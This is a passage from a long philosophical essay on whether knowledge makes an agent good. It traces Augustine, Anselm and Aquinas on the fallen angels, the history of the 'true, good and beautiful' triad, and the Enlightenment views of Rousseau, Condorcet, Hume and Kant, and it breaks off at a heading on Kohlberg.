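Augustine (AD 354–430), a teacher of rhetoric who later became a bishop in North Africa, believed his own life was a counterexample to Socrates. Book VIII of his *Confessions* describes the months before he became a Christian in Milan in 386. He wanted to give up sex and his career but couldn't bring himself to. He had once excused his delay by saying he wasn't sure of the truth, but he writes that by then he was sure (8.5.11).

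Augustine compares himself to a man who knows that he should get up but stays in bed, murmuring that he will only be a moment (8.5.12). Aristotle also used a sleeper to explain weakness of will, but his sleeper can't use his knowledge, while Augustine's is awake enough to know that he should be up.

Augustine says that the body obeys at once when the mind commands it, but that the mind resists when it commands itself to will something (8.9.21). This is odd, because the mind wouldn't give the order unless it already willed the thing. He concludes that it doesn't will it completely. Part of it wants the new life and part still wants the old one, so neither wish is strong enough to prevail.

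Augustine traces the old wish to habit. His will went wrong and produced desire, the desire became a habit as he gave in to it, and the habit became a necessity because he didn't resist it (8.5.10). He rejects the view of the Manichaeans, a sect he had once belonged to, that the conflict comes from two souls, one good and one evil. People can be torn between several bad plans or several good ones, so by that reasoning they would need a separate soul for each (8.10.23–24).

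Unlike Aristotle and the Stoics, Augustine finds the fault in what he wanted, not in what he understood. He was one of the most learned men in Milan, but his learning did not make him better. When a visitor told him about two officials who had given up everything after reading the life of a desert monk, he complained to his friend Alypius that uneducated people were taking heaven by storm while the two of them, with all their learning, wallowed in flesh and blood (8.8.19). He changed after he heard a child's voice chanting "take up and read" and opened a copy of Paul's letters (8.12.29), and he credited God with the change.

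A Platonist could reply that Augustine was sure of the truth but didn't yet know it in the way Plato required. There is some evidence for this in the previous book, where Augustine says he glimpsed the highest reality for an instant but couldn't keep his gaze on it (7.17.23), whereas Diotima's lover spends his life looking at Beauty. But Augustine says the weight of habit, much like Plato's lead weights, pulled him away. If habit has to weaken before a person can have this knowledge, then the knowledge can't be what weakens it.

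### The fallen angels

Augustine, like Plato and Aristotle, attributes much of our failure to do what we know is good to bodily desires, which suggests that a mind without a body might be good if it were intelligent enough. Medieval philosophers considered this case because they believed that the devil was an angel who had sinned. In their view, an angel understands far more than any human being, and its sin can't be explained by hunger, drunkenness or a bad upbringing. Readers who don't believe in angels can still treat them as a thought experiment.

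In his dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) says that a rational creature can want things for two reasons, because they would benefit it or because they are just (chapter 4). He imagines God making an angel one step at a time. If God gave it only the desire for happiness, it would pursue as much happiness as it could conceive of, and would even want to be like God. But it would be neither just nor unjust, because it couldn't want anything else (chapter 13). If God gave it only the desire for justice, it would again have no choice, and would deserve no credit (chapter 14). A morally good angel therefore needs both desires, and must keep its desire for happiness within the limits of justice.

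The devil wanted some benefit that God hadn't yet given him. Anselm admits that he doesn't know what the benefit was (chapter 6). The devil knew that he shouldn't will it and that he would deserve punishment, although he couldn't have known that God would punish him (chapters 22–23). When the student in the dialogue asks why the devil willed it, the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed it, and that nothing else caused him to (chapter 27).

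Anselm therefore denies that wrongdoing requires ignorance of what is right. The weakness of his account is that it doesn't explain why one angel fell and another, with the same two desires and similar knowledge, did not. Anselm would say that a choice that could be explained in this way wouldn't be free. Someone who finds this unsatisfying may suspect that the devil did misunderstand something.

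Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) gives more weight to the intellect, because he thinks we can want something only if we see it as good. In the *Summa Theologiae* he distinguishes two ways to sin (I.63.1, reply 4). An adulterer chooses something bad, so he must mistakenly see it as good, at least at that moment. But a person can also choose something good in the wrong way, like someone who prays but ignores the Church's rules about how to do it. He needn't believe anything false, because his fault is only that he fails to consider a rule he should have considered.

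Aquinas thinks that the devil sinned in the second way. The devil wanted to reach happiness by his own power instead of receiving it from God. He didn't expect to become God's equal, because he knew that was impossible (I.63.3). Aquinas thinks it more likely that the chief of the fallen angels was the highest angel, because the sin was pride and the most excellent creature had the most to be proud of (I.63.7). Such an angel could become proud without overestimating himself, unlike Plato's gifted boy, whom flatterers gave too high an opinion of himself.

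Aquinas says the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge (I.64.1), but it didn't make them repent. He thinks the way angels know things made their choice permanent. Human beings reason step by step and can go back over their reasons, but an angel grasps things all at once, as firmly as we grasp first principles, so it doesn't reconsider its choice (I.64.2).

An angel's mind grasps things all at once, so it is hard to see how it could fail to consider a rule. If the angel ignored the rule on purpose, Aquinas needs something like Anselm's unexplained choice, and if it didn't, the angel seems less to blame. Aquinas could reply that the rule concerned a happiness above the angel's nature and therefore beyond its natural knowledge.

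A Platonist would similarly answer that the angel knew a great deal but didn't know the Good. Aquinas agrees with much of this. He says the fallen angels have entirely lost the kind of knowledge that produces love of God (I.64.1). He also says that the angels who see God's essence can't sin, because God is goodness itself, and they can no more turn away from him than we can want something without seeing any good in it (I.62.8). The devil never had this vision. So Aquinas, like Socrates, believes there is a kind of knowledge that nothing can overpower.

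But he thinks that no created intellect can reach that knowledge by its natural powers (I.12.4). A Platonist who disagrees has to explain why the best intellect in creation didn't reach it. He could say that the angel, unlike Plato's philosopher, didn't love the Good enough to look for it. In that case the angel needed the love before it could have the knowledge, and its superior intelligence hadn't given it that love.

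## How the true, the good and the beautiful became a formula

Aquinas thought that the devil knew more than any human being and was still wicked, yet he also taught that everything true is good. These views are compatible because the second is about the things we know, not the people who know them. Philosophers since Plato had made similar claims about pairs of terms from among truth, goodness and beauty, but writers did not regularly name all three as a set until the eighteenth century.

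### Plotinus and the statue

Plotinus, who taught in Rome in the third century AD, considered himself an interpreter of Plato. He begins his essay on beauty (*Ennead* I.6) by rejecting the popular theory that beauty is symmetry. If it were, nothing without parts could be beautiful, but sunlight and single musical notes are. He adds that bad ideas can also agree with each other. "Self-control is foolish" agrees with "justice is naive", and neither is beautiful (I.6.1). So consistent beliefs aren't enough to make a mind good.

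Plotinus thinks that things are beautiful because they share in a Form, and that the soul recognizes something like itself in them. In the translation *Plotinus on The Beautiful*, the soul "rejoices and flutters her wings" at the sight of beauty and recoils from ugliness as something foreign (I.6.2).

Plotinus comes closer than Plato to identifying beauty with goodness. He says that in God the two are the same (I.6.6), but at the end of the essay he says the Good is the first beauty only in a loose sense. Strictly speaking, beauty belongs to the Forms, and the Good is its source and lies beyond it (I.6.9). In a later essay he warns that beauty can draw people away from the Good, as a sweetheart can draw a child away from its father (V.5.12).

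Plotinus also thinks that we have to improve before we can see Beauty. He tells anyone who looks into himself and finds nothing beautiful to work like a sculptor, cutting away and polishing until virtue shines out. He says a soul must become beautiful to see Beauty, just as an eye must become like the sun to see the sun (I.6.9). Good character is therefore a condition of the knowledge for Plotinus, whereas the modern claim requires it to be a result.

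William Inge based his interpretation of Plotinus, in a 1918 book, on truth, goodness and beauty. But the historian Kristeller points out in *The Modern System of the Arts* (1951) that this set of three does not occur in Plotinus' works.

### The nearest ancient triad

Proclus, who led the Platonic school in Athens in the fifth century AD, took a triad from the line in the *Phaedrus* that calls the divine beautiful, wise and good. According to the Prometheus Trust's *Good, wise and beautiful* (2026), he held that this triad extends through all the ranks of the gods.

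Kristeller denies that this is the modern formula. He says that *kalon* doesn't mean aesthetic beauty here, and that it seems arbitrary to interpret "wise" as "true". The second objection is a little harsh, because Proclus matches truth with wisdom, as he matches love with beauty and faith with goodness (*Platonic Theology* 1.25). But he thinks truth leads lesser beings up to divine wisdom, so he isn't using the words as synonyms. His system also doesn't require beauty and goodness always to coincide. In *The lover of the beautiful and the good* (2008), the logician John N. Martin uses Proclus' ideas to show how the two can diverge even if other value terms apply to the same things at higher levels.

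A Christian writer of about AD 500, who borrowed heavily from Proclus, called himself Dionysius after an Athenian whom Saint Paul had converted. Medieval readers believed he was that Athenian and gave him great authority. In *Divine Names* 4.7 he says that the Beautiful is the same as the Good, because everything looks to both as the cause of its existence and everything shares in them. He derives *kallos* (beauty) from *kalein* (to call), because God calls all things to himself. He discusses truth as a name of God in a different chapter (7.4), so he equates only two of the three terms.

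### Being, truth and goodness in Aquinas

*Transcendentals* are properties that belong to everything that exists. Some things are red and some are alive, but everything is one thing, for example. In *On Truth* 1.1, Aquinas starts from being, which he says is the first idea the mind grasps. We can narrow down "animal" by adding "rational", which comes from outside the idea of an animal, but nothing lies outside being. So the other transcendental terms can only make explicit something that the word "being" leaves unexpressed:

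| Term | What it makes explicit about a being |
|---|---|
| Thing | It has a nature of some kind |
| One | It is undivided |
| Something | It is distinct from other things |
| True | It can agree with a mind that knows it |
| Good | It can be an object of desire |

"True" relates things to the soul's power to know, and "good" relates them to its power to desire. The two terms therefore apply to the same things but differ in concept, like "daytime" and "the park's opening hours" when a park is open from sunrise to sunset.

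Beauty is not on the list. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I.5.4, reply 1), Aquinas says that beauty and goodness are the same in a thing, since both depend on its form, but differ in concept. The good is what all things desire, and beautiful things are those that please us when we see them, so beauty has to do with knowing. Umberto Eco concluded that Aquinas regarded beauty as a transcendental. Jan Aertsen disagreed, partly because Aquinas names only two powers of the soul that relate to everything, and truth and goodness already correspond to them.

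### Why the knower doesn't become good

Suppose a poisoner studies arsenic. On Aquinas' view, arsenic is true because a mind can know it, and good because it exists and has a nature of its own. So the poisoner is learning truths about something good, but this makes him no less likely to murder someone. He is also good in this sense because he exists, and he would still be good in this sense after committing murder.

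Aquinas avoids calling such a man good without qualification. He says a thing has being as soon as it exists, but is good without qualification only when it has the perfection it ought to have (I.5.1, reply 1). A man is bad because he lacks some virtue, just as an eye is bad because it can't see well (I.5.3, reply 2).

Aquinas also says that truth is primarily in the mind, whereas the good that we desire is in the thing (I.16.1). A doctor who learns what health is has a truth in her mind, but learning it doesn't make her healthy. Similarly, he says that knowledge of grammar makes someone a good grammarian but not a good man, because it gives him an ability without making him use it well (I–II.56.3).

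A defender might reply that moral truths are different, because people who learn what they ought to do are moved to do it. That may be true, but the reason would have to be something special about moral knowledge. The doctrine of transcendentals can't provide that reason, because it applies equally to everything that exists, including arsenic.

### From the analysis of taste to a set of three

The sociologist John Levi Martin traces how the three terms came together in *The Birth of the True, The Good, and The Beautiful* (2016). He finds that Renaissance writers sometimes used the triad, but only by accident. In fifteenth-century Florence, for example, Marsilio Ficino wrote in his commentary on the *Philebus* that the mind aims at truth in understanding, at the good in willing and at the beautiful in acting. In 1570 the architect Palladio mentioned a true, good and beautiful way of building.

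According to Martin, the triad became an important framework only in the eighteenth century, when a revival of Neoplatonism (the tradition of Plotinus and Proclus) accompanied a new interest in taste. Philosophers had long thought that truth and goodness might be parallel, and the analysis of taste gave beauty a similar position.

The second part of *The Modern System of the Arts*, by Kristeller (1952), describes this new interest. In 1714 J. P. de Crousaz published a treatise that analysed beauty as distinct from goodness, though he still applied the word "beauty" to mathematics and moral actions as well as the arts. In the second edition he replaced the chapter on music with one on the beauty of religion. In 1746 Charles Batteux grouped music, poetry, painting, sculpture and dance as the fine arts, whose purpose is pleasure.

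This changed what it meant to say that the beautiful is good. The Stoics had said that only the *kalon* is good, and Cicero translated *kalon* in that claim as *honestum*, "honourable". Kristeller notes that Plato doesn't mention works of art when he discusses beauty in the *Symposium* and the *Phaedrus*. Once readers associated beauty with paintings and concerts, a claim that had been close to a platitude about noble conduct became a doubtful one about people with good taste.

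Anthony Ashley Cooper, the third Earl of Shaftesbury, did much to revive the Platonic view in England. He wanted to show that people can love virtue for its own sake, as they can admire the sea without wanting to command it (*The Moralists* 3.2). In *Sensus Communis* (1709) he wrote that "all beauty is truth" (4.3), and in his *Characteristicks* of 1711 he connected all three terms (*Miscellaneous Reflections* 3.2):

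1. What is beautiful is harmonious and well proportioned.
2. What is harmonious and well proportioned is true.
3. What is both beautiful and true is agreeable and good.

In step 2, "true" seems to mean accurately formed, as when a builder calls a wall true. A forged signature can be true in this sense, with every stroke in proportion, and still deceive everyone who reads it. Step 3 also treats "agreeable" as if it meant "good", although a song can be agreeable without making anyone behave better.

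### Diderot's trinity

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, published a free translation of one of Shaftesbury's works in 1745. In his *Essays on Painting*, written in the 1760s, he says that the true, the good and the beautiful are very close to one another, and that a truth or a good becomes beautiful when we add some rare and striking circumstance. On this account, many truths are not beautiful. His example is the problem of how three bodies move under gravity, which is dry if the bodies are points on a piece of paper but grand and beautiful if they are the sun, the moon and the earth.

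Diderot's best-known use of the triad is in *Rameau's Nephew*, a dialogue that first appeared in Goethe's German translation in 1805. The nephew is a talented musician who flatters rich people for his dinners and is proud of having no principles. He announces that his trinity will conquer the world. In it, the true is the father, who begets the good, the son, and the beautiful proceeds from him as the Holy Spirit.

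The other speaker, a philosopher, asks how someone with such a fine ear for music can be so insensitive to virtue. The nephew suggests that he may have been born without the necessary fibre, or that he may always have lived with good musicians and bad people. His second explanation is close to Plato's view of how talented young men go wrong. The nephew, one of the earliest characters to recite the formula, is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a person who grasps beauty will also grasp goodness.

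### Separate faculties and independent values

The first writers to use the triad wanted to emphasize the unity of the human spirit. But Martin says it soon attracted people who divided the soul into faculties, such as thinking, willing and feeling, and assigned one of the three terms to each.

Kant's three *Critiques* (1781–1790) deal with knowledge, morality and judgements of taste, although he doesn't use the formula for them. By then beauty had gained some independence from truth and goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *18th Century German Aesthetics*, Joseph Addison introduced the idea in Britain in 1712 that we respond to beauty with a free play of our mental powers, which is pleasant in itself and needs no justification from knowledge or morality. Kant thought a direct interest in the beauty of nature was a sign of a good soul, but he remarked that experts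 in taste are usually vain, stubborn and prone to ruinous passions (*Critique of Judgment* §42).

The French philosopher Victor Cousin lectured on the true, the beautiful and the good in 1818, and published *Du vrai, du beau et du bien* in its final form in 1853. He traced all three to God. Cousin also translated Plato and edited Proclus, and Kristeller suggests that Proclus' passage about the beautiful, the wise and the good may have influenced him.

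Yet Cousin did not think beauty led to goodness. In the version of his 1818 lectures that a former student published in 1836, he says that we need morality for morality's sake and art for art's sake, and that the beautiful leads only to itself. In the later book he allows that beauty elevates the soul, but he still distinguishes the feeling for beauty from moral feeling.

In the last stage of Martin's history, people came to think of the three as values, and as "orthogonal dimensions" that can vary independently, as latitude and longitude do. They still used the formula, but it no longer expressed a connection between the three. The sociologist Max Weber took this view in his lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), where he called it a commonplace that something can be true without being beautiful, holy or good.

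### Nietzsche's attack

In a note from 1888, which his editors published after his death as section 822 of *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche calls it infamy for a philosopher to say that the good and the beautiful are one. If the philosopher adds "also the true", he says, "one ought to thrash him". His reason is that "truth is ugly", and he says we have art so that the truth won't destroy us.

Nietzsche believed that the world has no moral purpose and that suffering has no ultimate justification, so someone who looked at life honestly and without art would find it hard to bear. He also thought that what people call a good man is a sign of exhaustion, and he respected Christianity for consistently picturing that man as ugly. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (39) he adds that a doctrine isn't true because it makes people happy or virtuous, and that we might measure the strength of a mind by how much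 truth it can endure. If he is right, a more intelligent mind would see more of what is terrible about the world, and this would give it no reason to be kind.

He exaggerates, because plenty of truths aren't ugly. Mathematicians often admire the proof that there is no largest prime number. Still, a single ugly truth would refute the claim that all truth is beautiful, and the history of any war seems to include many.

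A Platonist can distinguish an ugly fact from the understanding of it. Aquinas says that an image is beautiful if it represents its subject perfectly, even if the subject is ugly (I.39.8), and a historian's account of a massacre might be admirable in a similar way. Nietzsche could answer that we are admiring the historian's art. But the account would be less admirable if it were inaccurate, so its truth seems to be part of what we admire.

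In *Is Truth Ugly?*, Schindler (2000) replies to Nietzsche as a Catholic theologian. He argues that God created the world out of love, so everything that exists is a gift. He cites the scholastic definitions, which connect truth with the intellect, goodness with the will and beauty with both, and argues that we first learn through beauty that truth and goodness are matters of love. For example, a baby who sees its mother smile discovers that what exists is lovable, and begins to love in return.

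Schindler acknowledges that he seems to beg the question against Nietzsche, who saw no such love in the order of things. Schindler offers an alternative picture of the world more than a refutation. He also postpones the question of how a love that includes the crucifixion can be beautiful, the point on which Nietzsche would challenge him most strongly.

Even if Schindler's picture is right, intelligence alone would not make a mind good. He says that seeing the truth is never first a matter of controlling or dominating what we know, and that we have to respect it as something other than ourselves. A mind that studied the world only to control it could collect any number of facts without seeing what he calls their beauty.

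### Did Socrates and Plato identify the three?

People still use the formula as though its meaning and origin were obvious. In an essay in *Comment*, a curator says he kept seeing "good, true, and beautiful" in writing about Christian arts organizations. When he looked for its source, he found a mixture of Plato, Plotinus, Genesis, Saint Paul and perhaps Keats. Florida International University's *PHI3800 Lecture 3* says more cautiously that classical thinkers saw "an affinity (if not an identity)" among the three concepts.

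Plato thought that truth and beauty depend on the Good, so "affinity" is a fair description of his view. "Identity" is too strong, because he says that truth is different from the Good and never presents the three as a set of equals. There is a better case that he identified beauty with goodness, but his clearest statements are about which things are beautiful and good. The outright claim that the Beautiful *is* the Good comes from Dionysius, more than 800 years after Plato's death.

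There is even less evidence that Socrates thought the true, the good and the beautiful were identical. Xenophon's Socrates equates the good with the beautiful, but only by making both depend on what a thing is for, and he doesn't include truth. Shaftesbury, who thought he was following Plato, is a better early source for all three terms together.

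## The Enlightenment dispute over whether knowledge makes people better

In *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* (1750), Rousseau has Socrates say that nobody, himself included, knows "what the True, the Good, and the Beautiful is". In Plato's *Apology* (21d), Socrates says only that neither he nor a politician he has questioned knows anything fine and good, so Rousseau added "the True".

The Academy of Dijon offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then a little-known writer from Geneva, won with an essay arguing that it had corrupted them.

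Socrates asked whether a person who knew the good would do it. The academy asked whether a whole society behaves better as its learning grows, and a society could behave better without anyone in it becoming more virtuous. Suppose only the moneylender in a village can read, and he cheats his neighbours by writing false sums into their contracts. If the neighbours learn to read, the cheating will stop, even though the moneylender is just as greedy as before.

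### Condorcet's chain

The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave a much more hopeful answer than Rousseau. His *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), often called the *Sketch*, divides history into nine periods and predicts a tenth. He wrote it while hiding from France's revolutionary government, and died in a prison cell in 1794. Near the end of the book, he suggests that nature has connected "truth, happiness, and virtue" by an unbreakable chain (p. 279 of the 1796 English translation), but he does not include beauty.

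Condorcet names several ways in which knowledge improves conduct:

- It weakens oppression. Priests in early societies kept medicine and astronomy to themselves, and ruled people who couldn't check what they said (pp. 29, 34). Errors in politics and morals rest on errors about nature (p. 236), so science undermines tyrants even when scientists never mention them.
- Printing makes truth hard to suppress. A ruler could once destroy an idea by destroying a few manuscripts, but now one free corner of the earth is enough to keep it alive (p. 149). Critics can also attack new errors before they take root (p. 147).
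- Education ends dependence. People needn't be equally learned, but they should know enough to manage their affairs, defend their rights and judge the officials they trust (pp. 263–264).
- Better laws bring each person's interest into line with everyone else's, so that honesty costs less (pp. 278–279).
- Understanding corrects the passions. People harm others mostly because they mistake their own interest, and their passions are violent because of "false calculation" or because they don't know how to resist them (pp. 277–278).

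The point about false calculation is close to Socrates' argument in the *Protagoras*. The other points mostly involve protecting people from one another's vices, as reading does in the village. They depend on how widely knowledge has spread. Condorcet says that knowledge, liberty and virtue become inseparable only when knowledge has reached the whole mass of a people, in many nations at once (p. 19).

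He describes rulers and churchmen around the time of the Reformation who privately saw through religion but thought they were entitled to deceive everyone else. He says their philosophy raised them above prejudice but also corrupted them (pp. 159–160). He doesn't claim that a learned elite will be good, and his argument gives little reason to expect good behaviour from someone who knows far more than everyone around him, because the priests were in that position.

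Condorcet admits that recent centuries had done "scarcely any thing yet" for human happiness (p. 245). The European voyages to America required a great deal of learning, and by his count the conquests that followed killed five million people (p. 152), which he blames on greed and superstition. He says that the benefits of knowledge depend more on its purity than on its extent, and that the vices of civilized nations come from a decline of knowledge (pp. 37–38). This makes his theory hard to refute, because he can say that any learned wrongdoer's knowledge was impure. He also made a more definite claim, that firearms and the expense of modern war had made great conquests almost impossible (p. 141), but within twenty years Napoleon's armies had entered Vienna, Berlin and Moscow.

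### Rousseau's corrupted nations

Rousseau says that morals decline as learning advances, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. In his account, philosophy began in Egypt, and then the Persians, Greeks, Romans, Arabs and Turks conquered the country in turn. Greece defeated Asia twice while its literature was young, but fell to Macedon after the arts had flourished. Rome began to degenerate in the time of its early poets. Constantinople preserved ancient learning amid treason, poisoning and murder. China gave its highest offices to scholars, but they couldn't save it from the Tartars. He contrasts these with the early Persians, the Scythians, the Germans and above all Sparta, which drove out artists and scholars.

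Many of these nations simply lost wars, which doesn't show that they were wicked. Their conquerors weren't always ignorant either. Philip of Macedon, who defeated the Greeks, hired Aristotle to teach his son. And the Spartans, whom Rousseau calls demigods, lived off the labour of the helots, a subject people they kept in terror.

Rousseau's account of how learning corrupts people is better than his history. He concedes that human nature was no better in simpler times, but says people could see through one another then, which spared them many vices. Now, he argues, refined manners hide envy and betrayal until it is too late. He also complains that societies reward talent over honesty, with a thousand prizes for fine discourses and none for fine actions. If he is right, education may make people better at seeming good without changing their motives.

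Rousseau also distrusts the printing press, which Condorcet would later praise, because it will preserve the "dangerous reveries" of Hobbes and Spinoza for ever. He calls virtue the "sublime science of simple souls" and says that its principles are engraved in every heart, so we need only listen to our conscience when our passions are quiet. This is closer to Socrates than one might expect, because virtue may still be a kind of knowledge, though one that a ploughman already has and that studying astronomy won't increase. Rousseau makes an exception for a few geniuses such as Bacon, Descartes and Newton, and wants kings to bring such people into their councils.

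Charles Bordes, in *Discours sur les avantages des sciences et des arts* (1751), replied that the golden age was a fantasy and that barbarism everywhere came before organized society. This is a fair objection to the idea that early nations were innocent, but it doesn't show that learning ended the barbarism.

Rousseau clarified his position in a reply to another critic, the exiled Polish king Stanislas. He says that inequality came first and produced wealth, which produced luxury and idleness. The arts then came from luxury and the sciences from idleness. On this account, learning is more a symptom of corruption than its original cause. Rousseau adds that burning the libraries would return Europe to barbarism without improving its morals, so even he did not think that knowing less would make people better.

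### Hume on reason and the passions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed with Condorcet about societies. In his essay "Of Refinement in the Arts" (1752), he says that industry, knowledge and humanity are "linked together by an indissoluble chain". But he had already argued that reason alone can't make anybody good. In his account, people in refined societies improve partly through company, because those who gather in cities to learn and talk grow used to treating one another kindly.

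Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), is answering the traditional view that virtuous people obey reason and resist their passions. By "passions" he means all desires and emotions, including mild ones. He argues:

1. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or works out matters of fact, such as what causes what (2.3.3.2).
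2. Mathematics alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to settle a debt or go to market (2.3.3.2).
3. Knowledge of causes doesn't move us by itself either. Learning that one thing leads to another affects what we do only if we care about at least one of them (2.3.3.3).
4. So reason alone can't make anyone act.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. Since reason can't produce an impulse, it can't hold back a passion (2.3.3.4).

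He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion can't be false because it doesn't represent anything. His anger, he says, no more refers to something else than his being over five feet tall does (2.3.3.5). This argument is less convincing, because people are usually angry *about* something. But he allows that a passion may rest on a false belief, and that someone may choose the wrong means to an end. In those cases he thinks only the belief is unreasonable. Without either mistake, he says, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger (2.3.3.6). He means only that someone with this preference might be perfectly well informed.

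Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that moral judgements don't come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone can't (3.1.1.6). He also distinguishes knowing virtue from conforming the will to it. Anyone who thinks that right and wrong bind every rational mind must therefore show that recognizing them would move every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. Hume thinks nobody can show this by reasoning alone, because we learn what causes what only from experience (3.1.1.22–23).

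### Calm passions

Most people have felt reason holding them back, so Hume needs to explain what they felt. He says that some passions are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning is also calm, so we confuse the two. His examples are benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a "general appetite to good" (2.3.3.8). On this account, the thirsty man in Plato's *Republic* may have used reason to learn that the water is bad, but his calm love of life, rather than his reason, opposes his thirst.

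What we call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones (2.3.3.10). It needn't be a moral achievement, since resentment can be calm too. For example, a man who smiles through an insult at dinner and ruins his host a year later has strength of mind.

Hume's explanation is hard to check. We barely feel calm passions, so our main evidence for them is that people act as if they had them. But people would act the same way if a judgement about what is best had moved them directly. Calm passions therefore make Hume's view consistent with our experience without proving it.

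### What better information changes

Hume still gives reason an important role. We can use it to discover that something we would want or fear exists, and to work out how to get what we want (3.1.1.12). If he wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it isn't (2.3.3.7).

Innkeepers in Hume's time sometimes sweetened sour wine with lead. Suppose three who do this don't know that lead is poisonous until a doctor tells them.

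| What the innkeeper wants most | What he does before | What he does after |
|---|---|---|
| A living that doesn't hurt his customers | Sweetens the wine with lead | Stops |
| Money | Sweetens the wine with lead | Carries on while nobody suspects him |
| To kill a rival | Sweetens the wine with lead | Gives the rival a much larger dose |

Learning about the lead hasn't changed any of the three men's aims, but the kind man now does less harm, the greedy man the same, and the murderous man more. Hume doesn't consider a mistake of fact a defect in moral character (3.1.1.12), so correcting it doesn't improve the kind man's character, though it leaves his customers much better off. If the customers also learn about the lead, the greedy man will probably have to stop, which is how Condorcet expected the spread of knowledge to work.

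### What a defender can say to Hume

Socrates could accept much of this. He thought that everybody already desires good things, so knowledge only needs to direct that desire, and Hume includes an appetite for good among the calm passions. But by "good" Hume means pleasure (2.3.9.8), and he thinks other passions can defeat this appetite. He says that people often knowingly act against their interest (2.3.3.10). Socrates would have to show that every mind desires what is really good and that no other desire could defeat that one.

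Plato would more likely reject step 3. Hume assumes that reason discovers only how ideas are related and what the facts are. If it can also discover that something is worth having, the discovery might create a new desire. A boy who finds fugues boring may learn how one works and then want to hear another. Hume would say the boy always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, while Plato would say he has noticed something good about the music and wants it for that reason. The example can't settle the dispute because it fits both descriptions.

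Even if Plato is right, only some kinds of understanding would change a person's aims. Cleverness, which Aristotle described as the ability to find the means to any goal, would not change them. Defenders of the classical claim therefore have to show that reason includes the ability to recognize what is worth wanting, and that this ability grows with the ability to find means.

### Kant's good will

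The German philosopher Immanuel Kant admitted in a private note that he had once despised people who know nothing, because he thought knowledge gave human beings their worth. He wrote that Rousseau corrected him (standard German edition, vol. 20, p. 44).

Kant begins *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that nothing in the world or beyond it is good without qualification except a good will. Understanding, wit and judgement are useful for many purposes, but they can be extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good (4:393). His word for "understanding" is *Verstand*, which an older translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, gives as "intelligence". He makes the same point about self-control and calm reflection, since a cool head makes a scoundrel far more dangerous (4:394). He also says a doctor's instructions for curing a man and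 a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions, if each works perfectly (4:415).

For Kant, someone with a good will does what is right because it is right. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price only to keep his customers does nothing wrong, but he doesn't show a good will (4:397). The same distinction applies to Condorcet's hope for better laws, because laws that make honesty profitable will produce more honest shopkeepers of this kind. Kant later wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because each would want laws to restrain the others (*Perpetual Peace*, 8:366). Those laws would make them behave well in public without making them morally better.

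### Bound by the law but free to break it

Kant nevertheless thinks that morality applies to every rational being. A simplified version of his argument runs:

1. If "do not lie" is a moral law, it holds for all rational beings and not only for humans (4:389). It therefore can't depend on what anyone happens to want, because wants differ.
2. "Take this medicine" applies to a patient only while he wants to be well. He can escape the command by giving up that aim, but he can't escape a moral law in this way (4:420).
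3. A command that doesn't depend on any aim can require only that we act on principles we could also will everyone to act on (4:420–421).
4. A being with a will acts on principles, and has to regard itself as free when it chooses them (4:412, 448). The requirement comes from its own reason, so it can't dismiss it as somebody else's rule.

For example, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own wouldn't get him the money (4:422). So he can't will that everybody act on his principle.

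Hume would reject the argument at the start, because he doesn't think moral laws hold for all rational beings regardless of what they feel. Many readers also doubt that the requirement in 3 rules out everything wrong.

Kant holds that the moral law binds all rational beings, but he doesn't infer that they will obey it. He says that a perfectly good will, such as God's, would follow the law without needing commands. Human beings have inclinations that pull the other way, so the law appears to us as something we *ought* to do (4:413–414). The man who makes the lying promise wants everyone else to keep their word but makes an exception for himself (4:424).

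Kant later qualifies what "rational" means. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he says that even the most rational being in the world might need its desires to set its goals. It could reason perfectly about how to satisfy them without ever suspecting that there was a moral law (6:26, note). Intelligence alone is therefore not enough even to make a being aware of its duty. The being must also have a kind of reason that can guide the will by itself, and Kant doesn't think we can infer this from its skill at calculation.

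### What a defender can say to Kant

Socrates would agree that talents are harmful in the wrong hands, since he told Meno that quick learning does harm without good sense. But he would ask what makes a will good. A person who wants to do right must have some idea of what is right, so perhaps the scoundrel's will is bad because he has a false idea of it. Kant would reply that the scoundrel already knows what is right. He says ordinary people can tell what duty requires without science or philosophy, and a philosopher need only draw their attention, as Socrates did, to a principle they already use (4:404). Socrates would be unlikely to accept that people already know what virtue is, since he had found nobody who could define it.

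A defender can also use Kant against Hume. Kant imagines a prince who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone innocent. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, even though he loves his life (*Critique of Practical Reason*, 5:30). Kant concludes that recognizing a duty can move us without help from any desire. Hume would suspect that a calm passion, such as sympathy for the innocent man, provides the motive. Kant himself concedes that nobody can explain how reason moves us by itself (*Groundwork*, 4:461).

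If Kant is right, everyone who recognizes the moral law has at least some motive to obey it, which is more than Hume allows. But the man may still give the false evidence. More intelligence might help him see through his excuses or invent better ones. Kant thought that people have a natural tendency to argue against the strictness of duty and to adjust it to their wishes (4:405), and clever people are usually better at this.

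## Modern versions of the claim, and the evidence from human beings

Kant thought people tend to argue themselves out of their duties. Several twentieth-century thinkers were more hopeful about how reasoning affects us, and psychologists and economists have since collected evidence relevant to both views.

### Kohlberg's stages

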